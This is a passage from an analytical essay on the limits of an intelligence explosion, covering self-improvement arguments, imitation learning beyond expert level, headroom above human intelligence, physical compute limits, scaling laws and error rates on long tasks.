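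Mahoney's bound is valid, but it does not limit capability in the way the maker argument requires, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. A fairly short program can contain the rules of chess and AlphaZero's learning algorithm, which together with the random numbers used in training determine everything AlphaZero learned. AlphaZero therefore has low complexity by Mahoney's measure, yet it plays far better than its designers. The post *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* adds that a short universal program can run a program of any complexity if someone supplies the description as data. In *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, Mahoney himself asks whether a simpler program could use brute-force computation to make up for having less knowledge.

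The bound also assumes a closed system. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asks for a simulation of self-improving agents that excludes selection by an outside test and outside information about how to improve. Real developers use both. A closed system can run out of improvements. Yampolskiy imagines a program that makes other programs faster and is then run on its own code. The first pass might yield a gain of 20 percent and the second 3 percent, and after a few more there would be nothing left to gain.

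Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that no program can intentionally make itself more capable. He argues that if a program rewrites itself and then solves a problem it could not solve before, the rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along. This argument treats anything a program could become able to do as something it can already do. By the same reasoning, engineers who can build a champion chess program are already chess champions. *contra anton* adds that people have reason to build a machine they could in theory simulate, because the machine may run much faster.

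### Whether imitation has a ceiling

Most of the outside information in a language model comes from people. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word of human text, and an ideal predictor of human text would write as people do. If the model learns only from human examples, it is not obvious how it could exceed them.

Robotics researchers have long dealt with this problem in imitation learning, where a system learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the quality of the demonstrations limits performance, even when the imitation is perfect. In *FetchMan* (2026), a humanoid robot learned to walk to an object and pick it up by imitating a scripted controller. As the researchers added demonstrations, the robot's success rate levelled off below the controller's.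 They considered this limit inherent in copying any fixed script. To get past it, they turned to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives a score for the results.

The ceiling is less firm than these cases suggest. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) calls the question of how a mimic could match or outperform its expert "a common point of confusion". One answer is that a mimic can learn from many experts and need not repeat all their mistakes.

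Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They took about a billion human games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023 and trained small language models to predict the next move. They trained each model only on games by players rated below a set cap, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500 depending on the model. The training data included the moves and the outcome of each game, but no ratings, board or rules. The researchers then rated each model through 300 games against the Stockfish program at three strengths, and counted a game as lost if the model failed to make a legal move in five attempts.

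The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, well above every player they had learned from. They did so only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable answer. At temperature 1, the model picks each move with the probability it learned in training. At 0.5, it squares those probabilities and rescales them, and near zero it always plays the most probable move. The table shows the effect in two invented positions, each with one good move.

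| Moves in the training games | Good move at temperature 1 | At 0.5 | Near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good move 60%, four blunders 10% each | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Good move 30%, one blunder 60%, another 10% | 30% | 20% | 0% |

Players err in different ways in the first position, so a low temperature acts like a majority vote and removes the errors. In the second, most players make the same mistake, and a low temperature makes the model repeat it every time. Zhang and colleagues proved that at temperature 1 a model in their idealised setting never outperforms its best expert, because it only reproduces the experts' average.

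They also proved that specialists' combined answers can be more accurate than any one specialist's. Suppose that five experts each know one of five fields and guess among ten answers in the others. Each expert is right 28 percent of the time overall. But in every field the correct answer is the most common one, so a model that always gives the most common answer is right every time. This may partly explain why language models can know more than any single person.

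In the chess experiment, the gains came mostly from a few positions. At low temperature, the estimated chance of beating the weakest Stockfish setting rose by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably well until they blunder at a critical moment.

The model capped at 1500 did not surpass the players whose games it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the gap between a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated player involves more than random mistakes. In positions common enough to compare, moves varied less in the stronger group's games. This supports their explanation, but the comparison left out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. Whether or not this explanation is right,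 the method stopped working far below the level of the best human players. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not have devised.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can surpass the sources of its training data: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. They studied these with simulated experts who each knew part of an artificial network of facts, and found that several kinds of diversity in the data help. Generalization matters most for intelligence beyond the human level, because denoising and selection draw on answers that some expert already gives. However, experts who recall facts from a network are very different from scientists looking for a new theory.

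Other methods add a goal besides imitation. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) combines copying an expert with a reward for exploring unfamiliar situations, and reports better results than existing methods. It attributes part of this success to tasks in which exploration also raises the score.

### When people cannot check the answer

The methods that work best for exceeding human performance, from Samuel's program to the reinforcement learning in *FetchMan*, depend on a test that can be applied without superhuman skill. The rules of chess determine who has won, a simulator can detect whether a robot has lifted an object, a computer can check a formal proof line by line, and software can be run against tests. Often no such test exists for a legal strategy, a philosophical argument or a plan for the next thirty years, so people have to judge the answer by how convincing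 it seems.

Ashby's arithmetic shows how much selection is lost when reviewers judge answers imperfectly. If reviewers can pick out the best thousandth of all answers but cannot rank the answers within that group, they supply only about 10 bits of selection, even if the system offers them a million candidates. Or they might be able to rank every answer, but by how convincing it seems, which might have a correlation of only 0.5 with how good it is. On the bell curve used earlier, the most convincing of a million answers would then be 4.9 standard deviations above average in persuasiveness but only about 2.4 in quality. Training a system on such judgements also rewards any error that reviewers find persuasive.

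Ashby's example has this difficulty. He wanted a machine to find a form of social organisation with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. Anyone can check these numbers once a society has adopted the plan. Before then, the machine has to search using a model of society, and people must judge whether the model is right. Wiener listed war and business competition alongside chess as contests without a complete theory. But a program can learn from the results of millions of games of chess, and nobody can fight millions of wars to learn from their results.

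The same difficulty arises in judging a more intelligent machine. Yampolskiy notes that a self-improving system would need to test for intelligence above its own level, which he describes as an unsolved problem. It would also have to weigh gains against losses, for instance when one version is better at chess and another at poker. Developers can partly avoid the difficulty by testing a new system on tasks whose answers they can check, but they then have to assume that success on those tasks carries over to tasks they can't check.

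Systems that judge their own work have so far done poorly. In their 2026 review, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang report that Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers, stops yielding improvements after a few rounds. They also cite Huang and colleagues, who found in 2024 that models without outside feedback could not reliably correct their own reasoning and often did worse after revising it. In 2025, Lu and colleagues found evidence that flawed reflection can even strengthen a model's false beliefs. More recent systems can rewrite some of their own code, but according to the review, even the most sophisticated, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, still depend on external benchmarks and human-written criteria.

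The review also discusses model collapse, in which successive models train on text that earlier models produced and gradually lose the variety of the original data. AlphaZero also learned from its own output, yet it improved. The difference is that the rules of chess reliably determined the result of every game, whereas the text that causes collapse is added to the training data without a quality check.

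This evidence suggests that unaided self-judgement works poorly in the systems researchers have tried, several of which are now old for the field. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang propose that current models fall below a threshold of self-knowledge that sustained self-improvement may require. Their review does not test this hypothesis against the simpler explanation that the models lacked a reliable judge. Some researchers are now trying to improve the judge as well. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, introduced by Iacob and colleagues in 2026, the evaluators evolve together with the systems they evaluate. That could improve judgement over time, but in a field without checkable answers, someone still has to determine whether the new evaluators are better than the old ones.

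## How much room there is above human intelligence

An intelligence explosion can't go far if there is little room to improve on human performance. This headroom is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. Tic-tac-toe has none, because an attentive child already plays perfectly. The problem itself can limit headroom, as when the weather is too chaotic to forecast months ahead. Headroom can also be limited because minds stop improving, and whether that happens near the human level depends partly on the kind of improvement.

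### Faster, more numerous or better in kind

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes three forms that a mind far beyond the human level could take. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises them as follows:

- Speed superintelligence does what a person does, but faster.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together.
- Quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

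Speed has the most obvious headroom. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, according to an excerpt from Bostrom's book in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. This ten-million-fold difference is between components, though, and a chip may need a great many cycles to do the work of one neuron firing. gapomochi's *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes Bostrom as saying that a simulated brain running ten thousand times as fast as a biological one could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and that at a million times the speed it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. At the lower of those speeds, four hours amount to about four and a half years of thought.

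In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing resources grow rapidly, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises far beyond the human level. He imagines a virtual world whose inhabitants are programs. If its operators speed up the whole world, the inhabitants notice only that the world outside seems slower. If they speed up only one inhabitant, it can think longer about each observation and should decide better, but it also gets fewer observations for each hour of its own thinking. Hutter suspects that there is a limit to what anyone can do with a limited amount of information.

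Suppose a scientist gets one experimental result a week and spends 40 hours thinking about it. If the scientist thought a thousand times faster but results still arrived weekly, each result would get 40,000 hours of thought, or about twenty working years. The last of those years would probably yield much less than the first. So thinking could get much faster, but the value of the extra speed depends on how much of the work has to wait for experiments and other outside events.

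There is no obvious limit on the number of minds either, since anyone with enough hardware can copy a program. It is less clear that many minds together are more intelligent than one. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote MIRI's reply to Chollet, attributes the crowd's failure to combine its brainpower to the low bandwidth of human speech. Hutter finds no clear positive correlation between the number of individuals who take part in a decision and the intelligence of the outcome.

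Copies of a program could avoid some of these problems. They could share a single goal, and Bostrom suggests that a billion of them could exchange data so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour. Together they would gain about 114,000 years of experience every hour, although much of it might be duplicated. But some work can't be divided. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one, while someone who works ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time.

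Quality is harder to judge because there is no agreed measure of it. One candidate is how much a mind can consider at once. Bostrom puts human working memory at four or five chunks of information. Towell argues in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that notebooks and databases don't lift this limit, because they store items without letting anyone consider all of them together. Suppose a problem depends on how 500 variables interact, which form 124,750 pairs. A person who can hold seven variables in mind, the figure Towell uses, can consider 21 pairs at a time and needs at least 5,941 looks to cover them all. Covering every group of three variables takes almost 600,000 looks.

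Towell's example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which succeeded after people with supercomputers had struggled with the problem for decades. AlphaFold shows that machines can exploit patterns too large for a person to survey, but it is weaker evidence that a wider working memory would improve reasoning in general. Towell himself attributes the human gift for abstraction to our narrow working memory, which forces us to simplify.

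Bostrom thinks that any one of the three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) could eventually develop the others. If so, a very fast mind or a very large group of minds might still get past a limit on quality that people cannot. A limit would have to hold back all three forms to stop improvement near the human level.

### What holds brains back

Several limits on human intelligence come from the brain's materials and from the way people are born, grow and die. The table's figures are Bostrom's, except for the brain's power consumption, which is the usual estimate.

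| Constraint | Human brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | About 20 watts | As much as its owner can supply and pay for |
| Size | Somewhat under 100 billion neurons, inside a skull | A warehouse or larger |
| Signal speed | At most 120 metres per second | Up to 300 million metres per second |
| Learning | Decades, starting again with each person | Copies start with what the original has learned |

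Signal speed limits how large a mind can be and still work as one unit. Suppose any part must be able to send a signal to any other and get a reply within ten milliseconds, which leaves five milliseconds each way. In that time, a signal travels 60 centimetres along a nerve, while light travels 1,500 kilometres. Bostrom concludes that an electronic system could be as large as a dwarf planet, eighteen orders of magnitude larger in volume than the largest biological brain that meets the same condition.

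By this test, the human brain could be much bigger. A sphere 60 centimetres across holds about 113 litres, more than 80 times the volume of a human brain, so slow nerves can't be the only reason human brains are the size they are. Bostrom mentions skull size and the brain's energy use, and adds cooling and development time as possible factors. These are constraints on animals, and they give no reason to expect the same size limit for machines.

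A machine can also grow after it is built. In a paper on the advantages of digital minds, Sotala points out that such a mind could move to more powerful hardware, while people cannot drastically upgrade their brains. Learning is the other big difference. Yudkowsky remarks that every new person has to learn from scratch, when copying and pasting would be much easier. Bostrom is more cautious about transferring memories, which requires a shared format, and he doesn't expect the first simulated brains to be able to exchange complex concepts this way.

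Machines still share some constraints with human brains. They produce heat, are slowed by the time signals take to travel between their parts, and need information about the world that thinking alone can't provide.

### The Landauer limit for 20 watts

Physics does set a minimum price for some kinds of computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. This allows a rough comparison between the brain and the best possible machine with the same power supply:

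1. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, so one joule pays for roughly 3 × 10^20 erasures.
2. Twenty watts is 20 joules per second, which pays for 6 × 10^21 erasures per second.
3. A simple arithmetic operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, according to Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). Twenty watts therefore pays for about 6 × 10^20 operations per second.
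4. Hutter cites estimates that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second.

On these figures, the limit is between 60,000 and 600,000 times what the brain does. The brain is still much more efficient than present hardware. Forethought estimates that chips in early 2025 performed about 10^13 operations per joule, so 20 watts would support only 2 × 10^14 operations per second, a fifth of even the lower estimate for the brain. Machines currently make up for this by using far more power.

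The bound is loose because it assumes a figure for the brain's computing power that nobody has been able to establish. Sotala reports a 2008 estimate that running a simulated brain would most likely take 10^18 to 10^25 operations per second. The top of that range is more than 16,000 times what the brain's 20 watts could power at the Landauer limit, so the highest figures presumably reflect the computation needed to simulate brain tissue in great detail. A machine might think as well with far less.

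The limit also applies only to operations that destroy information. A computer built from reversible operations, which keep enough information to run backwards, could in principle do better. And the calculation counts all operations, whether or not they are useful, so a machine could do 100,000 times as many as a brain and waste most of them. The calculation makes it implausible that physics puts a ceiling just above the brain, but it doesn't show how much more intelligent the best machine would be.

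### An estimate of the distance to physical limits

The research organisation Forethought extends this reasoning from chips to all of AI development. In a note, it estimates how far effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) could grow before reaching physical limits.

| Source of growth | Estimated room |
|---|---|
| Better software | A factor of 10^12 |
| Better chips | 10^2 with current technology, 10^6 near the Landauer limit |
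| More chips | 10^5 with solar energy collected on Earth, 10^14 with all the energy the sun emits |

The gains multiply, so software and chip technology together allow a factor of about 10^18. Adding chip production raises this to 10^23 with energy collected on Earth, or 10^32 with the whole output of the sun.

The software figure matters most for a rapid explosion, because better software needs no new factories. Forethought starts from an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10^24 operations, and assumes that training GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10^29. If each operation in the machine were as useful as one in the brain, the brain would be learning with 100,000 times less computation, so software could improve by at least that factor. Forethought then multiplies this by 10^4 to 10^10, an earlier estimate by Davidson and Houlden of how far the brain itself falls short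 of the best possible learner. For example, people spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, and their brains evolved through blind search. The combined factor is between 10^9 and 10^15, with 10^12 as the midpoint.

The chip estimates are better supported than the software estimate. They rest on measured efficiencies and a law of physics. The software estimate depends on a judgement about how much better than a brain a learner could be, which nobody has measured, and its high end is a million times its low end. Forethought calls its work a rough note and deliberately leaves out human constraints. It also says that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before any physical limit does. The estimate also doesn't establish how much capability a trillionfold increase in effective compute would add.

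### Ceilings below the physical limits

Discussions of an intelligence explosion sometimes assume that it would end only at perfect reasoning. Ord lists six places where it might stop:

- Intelligence itself: even an ideal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could still lose a game that favours its opponent.
- Resources: the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
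- The hardware paradigm: the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits.
- The algorithmic paradigm: the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same computing power.
- Training data: some knowledge, such as skills that people can't put into words, is largely missing from the data available.
- Earlier stalls: shortcomings in the first system may halt progress before it reaches any of these limits.

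The limits on intelligence itself and on resources are probably far off, but a particular kind of chip or algorithm could stop improving much sooner. Forethought estimates that present chip technology could improve a hundredfold, out of a physically possible millionfold, so it would stop at about one ten-thousandth of the physical limit. Developers can get past such a ceiling by inventing a new kind of chip or algorithm, but progress would pause unless they did so before the old kind stopped improving.

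A faster or larger system can't recover information that nobody recorded, so someone has to collect the missing data. Ord also allows that a system might break down as it grows larger and more complex, well before it is optimal in any sense.

Past growth gives little warning of a ceiling. Ord uses the standard equation for logistic growth, in which growth is nearly exponential at first and then levels off. The percentage growth rate is proportional to 1 − A/K, where A is the current level and K is the ceiling. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, capability can rise a thousandfold while its growth rate drops by only a tenth of a percent. By the time the rate has halved, capability is at half the ceiling and has only one doubling left. Steady progress is therefore compatible with a ceiling a few doublings away.

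### Whether people are already near the top

Hutter raises the possibility that intelligence has a maximum by definition. He and Shane Legg defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They measure it with a score between 0 and 1, based on an agent's expected performance across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. It would need infinite computing power, so real machines can approach its score but never reach it.

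Any score that averages performance between fixed limits has a maximum, so the existence of a maximum doesn't by itself rule out an intelligence explosion. The room for one depends on how far below the maximum people are. Hutter doubts that people are close to it, though he can't rule out that they are already near-optimal at achieving their goals. In that case machines would differ from people mainly in speed and in the information they have, and a person could follow what the machines were doing by watching a recording in slow motion. Hutter adds that even a small advantage might be decisive, just as a fraction of a second can decide a race.

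Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, comes closer to saying that people are near the top. In a post that Towell quotes, he compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller. Once a ball is nearly round, more work hardly matters. If an ideal learner needed 50 examples to master a skill and a person needed 60, no machine could cut the number by more than a sixth, however much its developers spent. Chollet treats speed and memory as separate advantages, which people can mostly get through tools.

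If Chollet is right, Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 10^4 to 10^10 for the brain's shortcomings may be far too high. The two claims don't directly contradict each other, because he counts examples and they count computation, and a learner might be nearly ideal in its use of one but wasteful with the other. Neither claim includes a measurement of the best possible learner.

In a 2017 essay, Chollet argues for limits on other grounds. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems, and infers that general intelligence does not exist. He argues that people and octopuses are each specialised in being what they are, and that a human brain put into an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He compares improving the brain without changing its body and surroundings to speeding up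 a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

Yudkowsky replies that the theorem averages over worlds without any regularities, whereas the actual world has many. He gives the example of predicting flips of a coin that may be biased. One rule always gives heads a probability of 73 percent. Laplace's rule calculates the probability from the flips so far, as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. If the coin lands heads 73 percent of the time, the fixed rule is slightly better at first. If it lands heads 7 percent of the time, the fixed rule stays badly wrong, while Laplace's rule gives 7.1 percent after 70 heads in 1,000 flips. A person is more general than either rule and would soon notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. The person and the octopus are both specialised, but the person's speciality is broad enough to include walking on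 the Moon.

Chollet also observes that people with exceptionally high IQs don't have exceptional power over the world and leave major problems unsolved. He takes this as evidence that intelligence is less powerful than its admirers believe. Yudkowsky answers that all human brains share nearly the same design. A new ability that depended on ten genes, each present in half the population, would appear in only one person in 1,024, too rarely for natural selection to favour them. He concludes that the most gifted people differ from everyone else by much less than other possible minds might. He tests arguments like Chollet's by asking whether they would also imply that people can't be much more capable than chimpanzees.

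The test is a good one, and Chollet's arguments from specialisation don't pass it. They show that intelligence has some limits, but not that those limits are close to the human level. His point about the environment is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky's favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go in three days and far surpassed the human experts. Its environment ran at machine speed, since a computer can play a game of Go in moments. But a system learning biology or politics has to wait for cells to grow and people to act.

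Yudkowsky rightly objects that needing some experience doesn't mean needing so much that it slows everything down, though it doesn't show that a little is enough either. His only figure on this point is a guess that AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times as fast might speed up progress by a factor of 50, even though they would have to make do with smaller experiments. That would still be a large speedup, despite falling far short of a thousandfold, but he offers the number only as an illustration.

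### The margin in games

Games give the clearest measurements, because players can compete on equal terms and the rules determine who won. Games also differ in how much better than the best person it is possible to play.

| Game | Machine's margin over the best people | Room left above the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Small | None |
| Chess | About 700 Elo points or more | Unknown, but probably small in terms of results |
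| Go | At least two handicap stones | Unknown |

Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues solved checkers in 2007, proving that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Yampolskiy cites the game as a case where no further improvement is possible, however intelligent the player. People had already come close to perfect play. Marion Tinsley, the leading player of the twentieth century, lost only a handful of games in more than four decades.

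People turned out to be much further from the top in chess. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is the highest any person has reached, while leading engines are rated around 3600 on lists for computers. A gap of 700 points means that an engine should score about 98 percent against Carlsen at his peak, though this estimate is approximate because engines earn their ratings almost entirely against each other. Strong engines now draw so often from the normal starting position that tournament organisers have them begin from unbalanced ones. This suggests that engines are approaching a ceiling on results, although nobody has solved chess.

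Go players can also measure a gap in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs on the board at the start to make the game even. In January 2018 Fine Art, a program made by the Chinese company Tencent, beat Ke Jie, then one of the world's best players, after giving him two stones. Professionals used to guess that they would need three or four against a perfect player. If they were right, the program was already at least halfway from professional to perfect play.

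With a two-stone lead, the program would win almost every game played without a handicap, though the lead sounds modest. A margin in games is therefore hard to translate into a margin in intelligence. The games do show that human champions hold no special place relative to perfect play, since they were near it in checkers and well below it in chess. Richer games can leave far more room than either, and Hutter notes that it is easy to design one that no computer could play perfectly, even if it used all the matter within reach.

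### From checkable tasks to general superiority

Games are an unusually favourable case for machines, because a program can easily practise many times and have its results scored automatically. The same is true to some extent of formal mathematics and much of programming. A machine's lead in such fields shows that human performance was not the limit there, but it is much weaker evidence about fields where results can't be scored reliably.

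Protein structure prediction, AlphaFold's field, lies somewhere between the two. Experimenters can check a predicted protein shape by crystallising the protein, but each check takes laboratory work. AlphaFold's success depended on learning from structures that scientists had spent decades determining this way, and many important problems have no comparable collection of correct answers.

It is also unclear what it would mean for a system to be generally ahead of people. In *Complementary Intelligence*, Togelius (2026) rejects the question of whether people or machines are "more intelligent" because it assumes a single scale and hides differences in kind. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that talk of exponential growth in intelligence also assumes such a scale. A system that proves theorems better than any mathematician but judges people worse than a child has no obvious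 place on it. Towell describes intelligence as a shape with many dimensions, so a system can extend far beyond people in one direction and fall short in another.

These objections count against the claim that being better than people at chess or mathematics makes a machine more intelligent overall, but they don't show that machines will always be worse than people at some task. A system could in principle be at least as good as people at every intellectual task and better at some, and it would then rank above them however the tasks were weighted. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine more strictly, as one that far surpasses people at all of them.

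To begin, an intelligence explosion would need only machines that are better than people at improving AI, whatever their other weaknesses. Researchers can test some of this work quickly, for example by timing a new algorithm to see whether it is faster. They have to wait much longer to find out whether other choices were right, such as which line of research would produce useful results in two years.

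## What more computing power buys

Even if AI could become much more intelligent than humans, each improvement takes resources. The simplest way to make a system more capable is to keep the same methods and use more computing power, or compute. The returns to compute look poor on some measures and good on others.

### Scaling laws

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Its loss measures how badly it predicts the words that actually come next. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next word, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

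In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power law in compute (C), in proportion to C^(−0.05). In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord calculates that halving the loss therefore requires multiplying compute by 2^(1/0.05), or 2^20, which is about a million.

| Increase in compute | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 11% |
| 70 times | 19% |
| 1,000 times | 29% |
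| 1 million times | 50% |
| 1 trillion times | 75% |

DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper found that loss flattens out even faster than a power law, because human text is partly unpredictable and some loss would remain however good the model is.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord says that developers have already achieved one halving. A second would take another millionfold increase in compute, and he thinks a third is probably out of reach. He cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, but they don't change the exponent, so the next halving still takes a millionfold increase. He concludes that AI progress is impressive per year but poor relative to the resources used.

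Loss is hard to translate into capability, though. When it falls from 6 to 3, the probability a model typically gives the right word rises from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 20. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Under the 2020 law, each increase should have reduced loss by only 19 percent, yet users could easily see the difference.

### Five fields with exponential growth in compute

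The same pattern appears in older kinds of software. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collected records of performance and compute in five fields. Within each field, performance rose by about the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Field | Gain per tenfold increase in compute | Yearly growth in compute | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
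| Chess | 242 Elo points | 38% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 95% | 104 |
| Weather, three days ahead | Temperature error lower by 0.33 °F | 51% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy score | 145% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 70% | 33 |

In some of these fields, the required computation multiplies for simple reasons. If each chess player has ten possible moves per turn, a program must consider 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six ahead. Weather models divide the atmosphere into cells, and halving a cell's size in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation.

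Exponential growth in compute turned these weak returns into steady progress. The compute used by chess programs grew 38 percent a year, or tenfold about every seven years. This growth accounts for about 34 of the roughly 38 Elo points the programs gained each year. The average error of three-day temperature forecasts in the United States fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017.

The evidence is much thinner for proteins and oil than for the games and the weather. Only five of about 200 papers on protein folding gave usable figures for compute. The oil result comes from BP alone, because the data on three other companies were too sparse or too erratic. It also leaves out that BP's success rate at a fixed level of compute fell by 14 percentage points a year as the easy wells ran out. BP's gains from compute cannot continue at this rate for long, since three tenfold increases in compute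 at 43 points each would take the success rate past 100 percent.

Thompson and colleagues attribute between 49 and 94 percent of the variation in performance to compute. But algorithms improved over the same years, and a fitted line can hardly separate the two effects. To support a causal interpretation, they point to engineers' own experiments, such as weather forecasters running a model for longer to see whether the forecast improves. Such tests show that extra compute helps, but not how much of the historical gain came from it. The paper also cites a study which found that modern chess software would have played at Kasparov's level on a single personal computer from 1994. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, was a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second. Software improvements that large are hard to reconcile with attributing 88 percent of the variation in chess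 performance to compute.

### Thorstad's inference

Thorstad uses these results to argue against the growth that an intelligence explosion requires. He observes that exponential growth in computing power has led at best to linear growth in performance on almost every available measure. If intelligence behaves the same way, even exponential growth in intelligence would require compute to grow faster than exponentially, and hyperbolic growth would require compute to grow much faster still.

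Thorstad's second argument uses Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent in fifty years. He expects many readers to find this implausible. He asks anyone who believes it to say which measure of intelligence they mean, and why a gain on that measure should bring a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

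Part of Thorstad's case depends on the choice of scale, a problem that also arises with Elo ratings. A gain of 242 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by four. If we measure chess programs by those odds, performance grows roughly as compute to the power 0.6, so exponential growth in compute gives exponential growth in performance. His more careful claim still holds, because 0.6 is below 1. A chess program with 33 million times the compute would have about 35,000 times the odds of winning.

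A less than proportional return to compute may also matter less than Thorstad suggests. If better algorithms double a system's efficiency, developers can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips instead of building smarter ones. Ord points out that in several recent models of an intelligence explosion, efficiency or labour explodes rather than intelligence. He treats these models as a lower bound, since developers could also use the freed compute to build smarter systems. Thorstad's argument counts against machines rapidly becoming smarter, but not against rapid growth in the number of machines as smart as today's best researchers.

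### Small errors and long tasks

A small reduction in errors can still let a system complete much longer tasks. By the formula given earlier, if its accuracy per step rises from 99 to 99.9 percent, the length of task it can finish half the time grows from about 69 steps to about 693.

This calculation favours more compute only if errors in actual tasks fall much faster than loss. When errors are rare, the length of task a model can complete is inversely proportional to its error rate per step, so a task ten times as long requires a tenth of the error rate. If that rate fell as slowly as loss does, a tenfold reduction would take 10^20 times the compute.

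Sinha and colleagues provide some evidence from a very simple task. In a further experiment with the running totals described earlier, they measured the longest list of numbers that leading models of 2025 could add up in one go with at least 80 percent success. The last column below gives the error rate per step, calculated from their results by assuming that every step is equally likely to go wrong.

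| Model | Steps completed | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |

All four models would score above 99.8 percent on a test of single steps, so the test would barely distinguish them, even though the best handled 18 times as many steps as the worst. These models could write out their reasoning before answering, whereas large models that had to answer immediately managed at most six steps.

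The assumption that steps fail independently is often false, because many models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues confirmed this by planting wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier turns. Even very large models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct but did worse when it contained errors.

Failures may also be concentrated in one kind of step. Suppose a model gets 99 percent of all steps right because it always fails at one kind and never fails at the others. It will finish a task of any length unless the task includes the kind it fails at. Making it more reliable on the other kinds won't let it finish longer tasks. Sinha and colleagues accept that success at keeping running totals is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks, because real tasks involve choosing among many actions and often have several correct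 plans.

Ord has proposed a model much like the formula for how AI agents perform on real tasks. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises the model as giving an agent a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the work. If an agent completes one-hour tasks half the time, the model implies that it completes two-hour tasks a quarter of the time. It would reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 19 minutes or less, and 99 percent only on tasks of less than a minute. A time horizon at 50 percent success is therefore much longer than the tasks one could hand over without checking the results.

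### The Epoch index and METR's time horizons

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Cunningham and colleagues report that if capability is defined as e^ECI, its elasticity with respect to compute is about 6.5. A tenfold increase in effective compute then adds 6.5 × ln(10), or about 15 points, to a model's ECI score.

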